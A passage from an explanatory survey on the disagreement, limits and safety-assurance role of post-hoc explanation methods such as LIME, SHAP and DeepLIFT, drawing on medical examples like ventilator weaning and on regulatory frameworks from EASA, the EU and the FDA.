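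Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME, on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two methods place at the same rank. If two lists of five have four inputs in common but only two at the same rank, the score is 0.4. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on their top 11 words. The methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression.

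On images, LIME's top patches overlapped by 95% with those of KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also switches patches off. But the pixel rankings from two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

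Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason for the conflicts. They show that eight common methods all fit a simple model to a complex one, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. Five of them are:

| Method | Altered inputs | What the simple model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | pieces switched off, with more weight near the original | outputs |
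| KernelSHAP | pieces switched off, with a different weighting | outputs |
| Occlusion | one piece switched off at a time | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | slight random noise added | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | all values scaled down towards zero | slopes |

Suppose a model scores a drug dose *x* as 4*x* − *x*², and a patient's dose is 3. The score is 3, and its slope at that point is 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so SmoothGrad would give the dose a weight of −2. If LIME switches the dose off by setting it to zero, the score drops from 3 to 0, so LIME would give the dose a weight of +3. Both weights are correct, because a dose of 3 scores higher than no dose, but a slightly larger dose would score lower. A reader who saw only "dose: +3" might wrongly conclude that the model favours a higher dose.

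Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best everywhere. If a simple model fits well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any model of its kind could achieve over all inputs. For doses between 0 and 4, the best straight line is flat at 2 and is off by at most 2. The line that matches the score's slope at a dose of 3 is off by 9 at a dose of 0. The theorem does not show whether the bad neighbourhood matters to anyone, and it rules nothing out when the model being explained is itself linear.

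Their experiments on a network that predicted life expectancy fit this account. Methods that switch inputs off did best when the test changed inputs to zero, and SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when the test added slight noise to them. A developer can therefore make either group look better by choosing the test.

Methods that answer different questions can disagree without any of them being wrong, so the user should decide on the question first. Agreement between methods does not show that they are right. For example, LIME and KernelSHAP query the model on the same kinds of altered copies of a letter, and if both only delete words, neither can distinguish classifiers A and B on letters without "warfarin".

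*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. This would be convenient for users, but it calls for caution because methods that agree can still miss the same fault.

### Influence on the model and cause in the world

An accurate attribution still describes only the model. Staff raise FiO2 when a patient struggles to breathe, so a network can learn that high FiO2 predicts ventilation, and a positive LIME weight for FiO2 would be accurate. Entering a lower FiO2 in the record would reduce the predicted probability of ventilation, but giving the patient less oxygen could make ventilation more likely.

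Querying the network cannot show what would happen to the patient, because the network gives the same output whether a value is naturally low or somebody lowered it. Finding out requires a trial, or a causal analysis that uses medical knowledge of how the values came about. Günther and colleagues warn that a doctor may read SHAP values as a guide to what would happen to a patient if somebody acted on the highlighted input.

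An explanation can also list an input that the model does not use. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced the pattern without using race directly. A score that affects racial groups differently may still be unfair, but the remedy depends on which inputs produce the difference.

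The same error can occur with distilled trees, because Wu and colleagues fit them to real records, in which inputs vary together. Suppose a network uses only breathing rate, and 95% of patients have both fast breathing and high carbon dioxide or have neither. A tree that tested only carbon dioxide could then agree with the network for 95% of patients. A doctor would find the test medically sensible and have no reason to doubt it.

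LIME's usual sampler for tables largely avoids this problem by varying each input separately, but the copies it produces are unrealistic. If the copies are drawn from real records instead, the explanation can again list one input in place of another that is correlated with it. The unrealistic copies may therefore be better for learning what the network computes, while real records may be better for learning how it treats ordinary patients.

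### Readable models or explained ones

Rudin concludes that people should use readable models in high-stakes settings instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin's central argument is that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace the model. If an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which ones, Rudin sees no basis for trusting either the explanation or the model.

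This goes a little too far. A statement such as "the output does not depend on sodium" can be exactly right about a model without reproducing it. A user can also sometimes detect where an explanation fails, for instance by running a distilled tree alongside the network. The warfarin example supports Rudin's position better, because the explanation there is right and still does not reveal the danger. If classifier B were a short list of rules, one of them would be "if the letter contains warfarin, not urgent", and anyone who read the list would find it, even without a letter containing the word.

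Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. A readable alternative predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, the two models were about equally accurate. The readable model is also easier to use correctly. If staff make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

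The results for tree regularisation are less favourable to Rudin's claim. On both ventilation and speech, a decision tree had a lower AUC than the network without a tree penalty. But the tree was a standard one, whereas Rudin recommends readable models that experts build and refine over several rounds. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but that reading the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. Rudin concedes that this work takes expertise and computing time that many organisations lack.

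Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still help. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, yet people still rely on them. Simplified scientific models are strictly false but improve understanding. In one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how changing a model's input would affect its output.

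Their most direct evidence is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when the system also highlighted the influential parts of the image. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. This benefit is real, and Rudin's argument gives no reason to dismiss it. But the gain in accuracy is an average over the images in one study, so we can learn little from it about a fault that appears in one image in 10,000.

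Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge that in some studies explanations made people more likely to defer to the system, or made the person and system perform worse together. In another study they mention, meaningless explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Several studies cited by Günther and colleagues found that a model's builder can also make its explanations look benign.

One remedy they suggest is to make doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, which could well reduce deference. Another is to combine several explanations. This could average out noise, but explanations of letters without "warfarin" would be no more useful together than separately. The comparison with human experts also has a weakness, because a patient can ask a second doctor, who will probably have different blind spots, whereas every hospital that installs the same network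 gets the same fault.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hatherley and colleagues mainly ask whether an explanation helps a doctor who already has an opaque system, and the lung study suggests that it sometimes does. Rudin asks whether the hospital should have installed that system. In discussing a network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, Rudin grants that an explanation can expose a fault. An explanation of the network's output for such an X-ray could reveal the problem because the word is in the image.

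Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. The proposal does not define equal performance and offers little guidance when no readable model comes close. A weaker proposal would require organisations introducing an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable methods on the same task. For ventilation, the hospital would see an AUC of 0.878 for the network and 0.851 for the decision tree. Across 1,000 random pairs of one case that led to ventilation and one that did not, the network would rank about 27 more pairs correctly than the tree. The hospital could then decide whether that gain justified using a model whose rules nobody can read.

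## What safety validation requires and where explanations fit

A hospital that accepts an opaque model for its accuracy still has to show that the model is safe to use. Engineers work towards this in steps. They identify what could cause harm, set requirements that keep the risk acceptable, verify that the system meets them, validate that it suits its intended use, and monitor it in service. Each step needs its own evidence, and an input attribution helps with some steps much more than others:

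| Step | Evidence it needs | What an input attribution can add |
|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards | medical knowledge, past incidents, analysis of how each part could fail | a lead, such as unexpected reliance on one input |
| Set safety requirements | a judgement about how much harm is tolerable | very little |
| Verify | tests on representative cases, proofs, checks of the software | help in finding out why a test failed |
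| Validate | trials or realistic simulations with the intended users | a list that doctors can compare with what they know |
| Monitor | incoming data, outcomes, incident reports | help in investigating an incident |

### From a hazard to a requirement

Jia and colleagues worked through part of this chain for a network that advises on weaning, or taking a patient off a mechanical ventilator. Removing the breathing tube too early can force staff to put it back, sometimes urgently. Removing it too late prolongs the patient's discomfort and the risk of complications such as pneumonia. Both errors are hazards, meaning situations that could lead to harm.

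Engineers usually rate a risk by combining the likelihood of the harm with its severity. If the risk is too high, they add a requirement that makes the hazard less likely or limits its consequences. For example, a hospital could cap the share of patients the network wrongly classifies as ready and require a doctor to examine each patient before removing the tube.

The paper's requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely", where extubation means removing the breathing tube. Nobody could test this as written. A testable version might be that, of every 1,000 patients the network predicts are ready, no more than a stated number need the tube again within 48 hours. Somebody has to choose that number, and no explanation of the network can determine what it should be.

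Jia and colleagues point out that such choices are hard in medicine, because doctors disagree about treatment and their own performance varies. They suggest that when nobody can specify exactly what the network should do, explanations can partly make up for the missing requirement by letting doctors check whether its predictions depend on sensible clinical factors. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker check because a list of sensible factors has no pass/fail threshold.

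Explanations can also suggest hazards. An attribution might well have drawn attention to the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. But an attribution can't show that a list of hazards is complete, and some hazards lie outside the model, such as a nurse misreading the display or a sensor failing.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a hospital requires a network to fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the hospital needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%. With fewer, a network that fails at rate *p* could too easily pass by luck. For *p* = 1/10,000,

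*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A handy approximation is 3/*p*. If one trial fails, the hospital needs about 47,400 trials in total to make the 1-in-10,000 claim.

The trials must also be independent and come from the setting where the hospital will use the network. Thirty thousand hourly records from 1,000 patients provide much less evidence than data from 30,000 patients, because records from the same patient resemble each other. McDermid and colleagues tested two weaning networks on 231 hospital admissions. Even if a network made no dangerous errors in any of them, that result would only support a claim that fewer than about 1.3% of admissions involve one.

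Explaining one prediction with LIME can take 5,000 altered copies of the input, but these shouldn't be counted as extra trials. They are all variations on one case, and nobody knows the right answer for any of them, so the network's outputs on them can't be checked for correctness.

Explanations can be very efficient at finding faults. If LIME shows that a prediction depends on the patient's ID number, that single case can be strong evidence against the network and gives the developer a reason to investigate. But even thousands of normal-looking explanations don't establish a low failure rate.

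Engineers also ask how much of a system their tests have exercised. In ordinary software, they can check that the tests ran every branch of the code. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing safety evidence, explains that this measure reveals little about a trained network. Researchers have proposed alternatives based on the network's structure, but nobody has established what level of coverage is enough.

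### A proof over a region and a fit to samples

Developers can sometimes prove that a network meets a requirement instead of testing it. One method uses a solver, a program that searches for any input in a region that would change the network's decision. If the solver shows there is none, the decision is the same throughout the region. Another method, abstract interpretation, calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed.

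The toy network from the first section shows how such limits work. One unit computes *r* − *o* and the other *r* + *o*, both replace negative results with zero, and the score is the first unit minus the second. Let the breathing rate *r* be anywhere from 1 to 2 and blood oxygen *o* anywhere from −1.5 to −0.5. Then:

- *r* − *o* is between 1.5 and 3.5, and so is the first unit's output.
- *r* + *o* is between −0.5 and 1.5, so the second unit's output is between 0 and 1.5.
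- The score is therefore between 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and 3.5 − 0 = 3.5.

No patient in this region can get a negative score. The proof covers infinitely many combinations of values without running the network on any of them.

The true range of scores is 1 to 3. The calculated limits are wider because the method treats the two units as if they could vary independently, although both depend on *r* and *o*. The method therefore can't prove that the score stays above 0.5, even though the true minimum is 1. This error is on the safe side, since the method never proves something false. Dividing the region into smaller pieces gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

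LIME's samples give no such guarantee. If the network has a fault in one ten-thousandth of the region LIME samples, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 copies all miss it. If one copy does land on the fault and the network's output there is wrong by 0.8, that copy adds only about 0.0001 to the average squared error when all copies count equally, so the surrogate would hardly change. LIME describes the network's general tendency, but safety requirements are often about its worst case, which the proof limits.

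A proof that the network gives the same decision throughout a region doesn't show that the decision is right. Ashmore and colleagues add that a region defined by mathematical distance may have little to do with the changes a system will meet. In a self-driving car, for example, tolerating changes in weather matters more than tolerating changes in image contrast. When a proof fails, the method may produce a counterexample that developers struggle to interpret. An attribution could help them, because they already have the problematic input and want to know which parts of it matter.

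### Two gaps between one case and the whole model

Ashmore and colleagues valued global explanations because these let engineers reason about everything a model might do. But they wrote in 2019 that no global method gave people useful, context-relevant insight into complex models, and that there was no systematic way to infer a model's global properties from local explanations.

Neither gap appears to have closed for large networks. Distilled trees are global explanations, but Wu and colleagues obtained theirs from small networks, and the trees disagreed with those networks in roughly a tenth of cases. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, still describe the internal mechanisms of large networks as impossible to interpret in causal or mechanistic terms.

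SP-LIME and averaged attributions can summarise many local explanations, but they don't establish a network's global properties, because the summary covers only the cases that were explained. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, describes LIME explanations combined across samples as an approximation of global patterns. Günther and colleagues' positive results don't solve this problem either, because they require a simple model, and the networks people most want to explain are rarely simple.

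### The ventilator-weaning case

Jia and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records, to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off the ventilator in the next hour. Their network takes 25 inputs. They compared six kinds of model by AUC:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 0.923 |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 |
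| Decision tree | 0.808 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.748 |

Complexity alone did not improve performance, since logistic regression beat both the ordinary network and the random forest. But the convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights repeatedly across its input, did much better than logistic regression. Across 1,000 random pairs of one patient who was ready and one who was not, it would rank about 96 more pairs correctly. Jia and colleagues chose it for its performance, but said logistic regression would be the right choice if being able to read the model mattered more.

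They describe LIME but did not apply it to this network. They used three other methods, each for a different purpose.

Influence functions helped them choose the training data. These estimate how the error on one test case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more:

influence = −(slope of the test error) × (slope of the training example's error) / (curvature of the total error).

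For a network, the slopes are lists with one entry per weight, and the curvature is a large table of numbers. Suppose instead that a model has a single weight and predicts 3, the average of the training values 1, 2 and 6. If its error is half the squared gap between the prediction and the true value, the curvature is 1. For a test case whose true value is 2, the influence of the 6 is −(3 − 2) × (3 − 6) = +3. Counting the 6 more heavily in training would increase the test error, so it is a harmful example. The influence of the 1 is −(3 − 2) × (3 − 1) = −2, so it is helpful.

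Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to train on patients whose extubation had failed, meaning they had needed the tube again within 48 hours. They trained one network without these patients and one with them, and the accuracy differed only slightly. They then picked a random test case on which the two networks disagreed. The network trained without failed extubations correctly predicted that the patient still needed ventilation, while the other wrongly predicted that the patient was ready for extubation. Three of the 15 most harmful training examples for that wrong prediction were failed extubations. Among the most influential failed extubations, more were harmful than helpful, so Jia and colleagues left patients with failed extubations out of the training data.

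This is a sensible way to follow up a suspicion, but the analysis covers only one test case. Because the networks had similar accuracy, the one trained on failed extubations was probably right in other cases, and these might have supported the opposite conclusion.

The second method, DeepLIFT, showed which inputs the network relied on. It compares each unit's activity with its activity for a reference input, then traces the differences back to the inputs. This lets it detect contributions that methods based on slopes can miss. Suppose a unit's output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, then stays flat. At *x* = 3 the slope is zero, but the output is 1 higher than at a reference of *x* = 0, and DeepLIFT credits *x* with that increase.

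Averaged over the dataset, the five most important inputs were the patient's sedation level, FiO2, ventilator mode, the peak pressure as the patient breathes in, and PEEP, the pressure the ventilator maintains at the end of each breath. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. The ranking agreed with a published weaning checklist and what clinicians expected.

The analysis is less reassuring than it looks. If an input raises the output for half the patients and lowers it equally for the rest, its signed contributions average to zero, so a low average for age would not prove that the network ignores age. The reference input combined the lowest value of every feature, which probably describes no real patient. Staff also choose the ventilator's mode, and if they switch modes when they already plan to wean a patient, the network's output may partly reflect that plan. A doctor might not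 notice this, because the mode would seem a sensible input.

McDermid and colleagues give a stronger example of what attributions can add. They compared a convolutional network that was 86.5% accurate with another deep network that was 87.1% accurate on the same task. According to DeepLIFT, the second network relied more on age and gender, while the convolutional network gave those inputs almost no importance and relied more on things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. Accuracy alone gives little basis for choosing between them. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the convolutional network is less biased, because a model that doesn't use gender can still treat men and women unfairly. But the attributions would prompt a regulator to ask about bias.

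For the third method, Jia and colleagues used counterfactuals, which are altered records that change the network's decision. They generated these with a tool called DiCE for a 78-year-old woman whose output was 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue:

| Altered record | Inputs changed | New output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.36 |

All three records lower PEEP from 10 to 5, add a successful trial of unaided breathing and change the ventilator's mode. Jia and colleagues take the minimum of five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient, since no single odd reading seems to determine the network's output. They acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show that the network is robust.

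Even for this patient, DiCE may have missed a smaller change that would also flip the decision, because it searches for records that are varied and plausible as well as close to the original. Its examples show that five changes are enough, but it would take an exhaustive search or a formal proof to show that no set of four would work.

Finally, Jia and colleagues arranged the evidence in a diagram using Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks a claim into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. The top claim is that the network meets the requirement for timely predictions. Below it are claims about the data, the choice of model, the training, and verification and validation. Influence functions support the claim about training, counterfactuals support the claim about robustness, and DeepLIFT supports the claim that the network has learned valid clinical associations.

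The authors acknowledge that the argument is incomplete. They did not develop the branches on data quality and technical validation, and they marked those on training and robustness as needing more work. They say that this evidence would not justify using the network on patients, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

### Why explanations help with clinical but not technical validation

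Jia and colleagues divide the evidence for a medical model into three parts. Performance covers measures such as the rate of false alarms. Technical validation shows that the software was built correctly, is reliable, and gives the same output for the same input. Clinical validation shows that the output is meaningful for patients in the intended setting.

They see no role for explanations in technical validation, because engineers already have more direct methods, such as precise specifications, test coverage and static analysis (checking code for errors without running it). If the installed software reads temperatures in Fahrenheit when the network expects Celsius, an attribution might look odd, but checking the units would find the mistake faster and more reliably.

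In clinical validation, doctors have to judge the network for themselves because nobody can write down a full specification of good clinical judgement. A ranking of the network's inputs by importance gives them something to assess. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to rules because, they argue, doctors can more easily agree on which factors matter than on exact rules. They also cite evidence that a doctor may lack confidence even in a rule that was right on every test case.

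Agreement may be easier partly because a ranking gives less information. If it shows only the size of each input's influence, doctors could approve it without learning what rule the network applies to those inputs.

Jia and colleagues give several reasons why explanations are not enough to assure safety. Researchers have no agreed way to evaluate explanations, and two evaluations cited in the paper gave different results for plain gradients. Jia and colleagues also accept Rudin's objection to approximate explanations, and agree that an explanation doesn't justify a model's behaviour. They expect the justification to come from clinical judgement, so the value of an explanation depends on whether the doctors reading it can recognise a problem.

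### Monitoring the network in use

Approval before use depends on assumptions that may stop being true. Ashmore and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's inputs, its surroundings, its internal state and its outputs. They also say that the wider system must tolerate an occasional wrong output by detecting it and replacing it with something safe. If a blood oxygen sensor came loose, for example, the ventilator system could withhold its prediction and alert a nurse.

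Gigiu proposes monitoring explanations too, to detect changes in the reasons for a model's predictions. This could be useful when developers retrain a model. But if the network hasn't changed and the explanation method uses fixed settings and a fixed random seed, the average attributions can change only because the patients have. Monitoring the inputs would detect that more directly, although attributions could help show which changes affect the network's predictions.

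Some dangerous changes would not affect the attributions. For example, a new treatment might make patients with the same readings much more likely to recover. The network would give the same outputs for the same reasons, but those outputs would now be wrong, and only the patients' outcomes would reveal this.

Local explanations are probably most useful after an incident. The absent-word proof in the previous section depends on nobody having an input that triggers the fault, but an investigator has the case that went wrong. Ashmore and colleagues therefore recommend recording at least the model's inputs, and its internal state if that changes over time. They do not specify how often to record this information or how long to keep it.

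### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

An explanation used as safety evidence needs evidence of its own. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable argument for this purpose. The top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context, and it rests on three supporting claims:

- The method is right, meaning that it explains what people need to know and does so faithfully.
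- The context is right, meaning that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place.
- The format is right, meaning that those people can understand it.

A good R² would not be enough to show that LIME's explanations of the ventilator network are faithful, and the claim about their format would need a test with the doctors and nurses who will use them. Dieber and Kirrane's results suggest that LIME's standard display might fail that test. The right time for an explanation also varies. A doctor may need one with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car's decisions may need explaining only after an incident.

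Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two neural networks. The first turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and referral. Doctors follow much the same steps, so they can check the map before considering the diagnosis. Neither network is interpretable on its own, but the system as a whole is easier to follow. The map is an intermediate result that the system actually uses, rather than an approximation made afterwards. Doctors still can't see how the second network gets from the map to the diagnosis.

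Ward and Habli also warn that an explanation can match a model closely and still mislead. Their pattern supports a claim about interpretability, but a hospital would still have to connect that claim to a particular hazard. They leave a firmer link between interpretability and other safety properties to future work.

Gigiu's proposal tries to make that connection within Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Gigiu is an independent researcher, so this is not NHS policy. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, already require a log of hazards, a safety case and monitoring after release, but they don't define how to provide evidence about an AI model's reasoning. The proposal adds explanations to existing documents at five points:

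| Stage | Evidence from explanations | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | global importance of inputs, signs of bias | hazard log |
| Verification and validation | LIME or SHAP for individual cases | clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | tests of whether clinicians can use the explanations | clinical evaluation report |
| Controlling risk | summary linking explanations to safety claims | clinical safety case |
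| Monitoring after release | changes in explanations over time | surveillance plan and reports |

The paper illustrates this with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis. SHAP values showed that the model relied too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate, which could make it miss unusual cases. The developers logged this as a hazard, added data and retrained the model. New SHAP values looked more balanced, and LIME explanations of individual predictions matched medical expectations.

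This simulated example shows where the documentation would fit, but it can't show that the process makes patients safer. It also evaluates the repair by the explanations and gives no figure for missed cases of sepsis. A team could retrain a model until its attributions looked right without reducing the number of missed cases. Gigiu describes explanations as core safety evidence in one place and as corroborative rather than conclusive in another, and the more cautious description fits the evidence better.

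### What regulators ask for

Europe's aviation rules on AI are still in draft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements of the proposed framework, alongside technical robustness and measures to reduce safety risks. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

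One EASA guidance paper separates explanations used during development or after operations from those used during operation. An engineer or accident investigator can study an explanation for days, whereas a pilot may have seconds. The distinction matters more as systems become more independent. EASA defines its highest level of AI as systems that may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. When nobody is there to read an explanation, it can help only before or after the flight. EASA's draft guidance from June 2026 extends to such systems.

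*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, non-binding research report, places explanations within a longer process. It describes work by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops flight software. Aviation engineers traditionally move from requirements down to a design and back up through tests, a sequence they draw as a V. For neural networks, the report adds steps for managing data, training the network and checking what it learned, which turns the V into a W.

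Several of these steps have little to do with which inputs influence a network's output. For example, engineers often have to modify a trained network to run on an aircraft's hardware, and they must show that its performance guarantees still hold after the change. A LIME explanation of the original network would not show this.

The EU AI Act applies to many industries. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It doesn't prescribe LIME or any other method. A clear account of a system's purpose, accuracy and known limits may serve this aim better than a chart of feature weights.

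The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act and EU aviation law, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) reports that new rules under the Act apply from 2 December 2026. Developers need to check the amended text to see which duties already cover their product.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. According to Jia and colleagues' 2022 account, an FDA workshop treated explainability as one component of the much broader idea of transparency. The FDA also helped write a set of principles called Good Machine Learning Practice. Gigiu highlights two of them, one on how well people and the AI system perform together and the other on what information users receive. An attribution could contribute to both, but the test of the human–AI team has to measure what doctors do with the attribution.

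### Safety cases for general AI systems

Safety cases for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, face a more basic problem. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional cases assume a system with clear limits and known ways of failing. Developers of general-purpose AI often discover what it can do only after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to test its output against, and an outside company may update the underlying model without warning.

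Lee and colleagues therefore propose safety cases that developers keep updating. A case might claim that a system lacks a certain dangerous ability, stays within stated limits, or is no worse than the process it replaces. Evidence can come from tests, experts, formal methods, comparisons, studies of the model's mechanisms and records of its use. A list of the words that influenced one refusal would be weak evidence that a model cannot help with a cyberattack. Reviewers would want to see determined attempts to get that help, including with new prompts and additional training, and would want developers to repeat the tests after each update.
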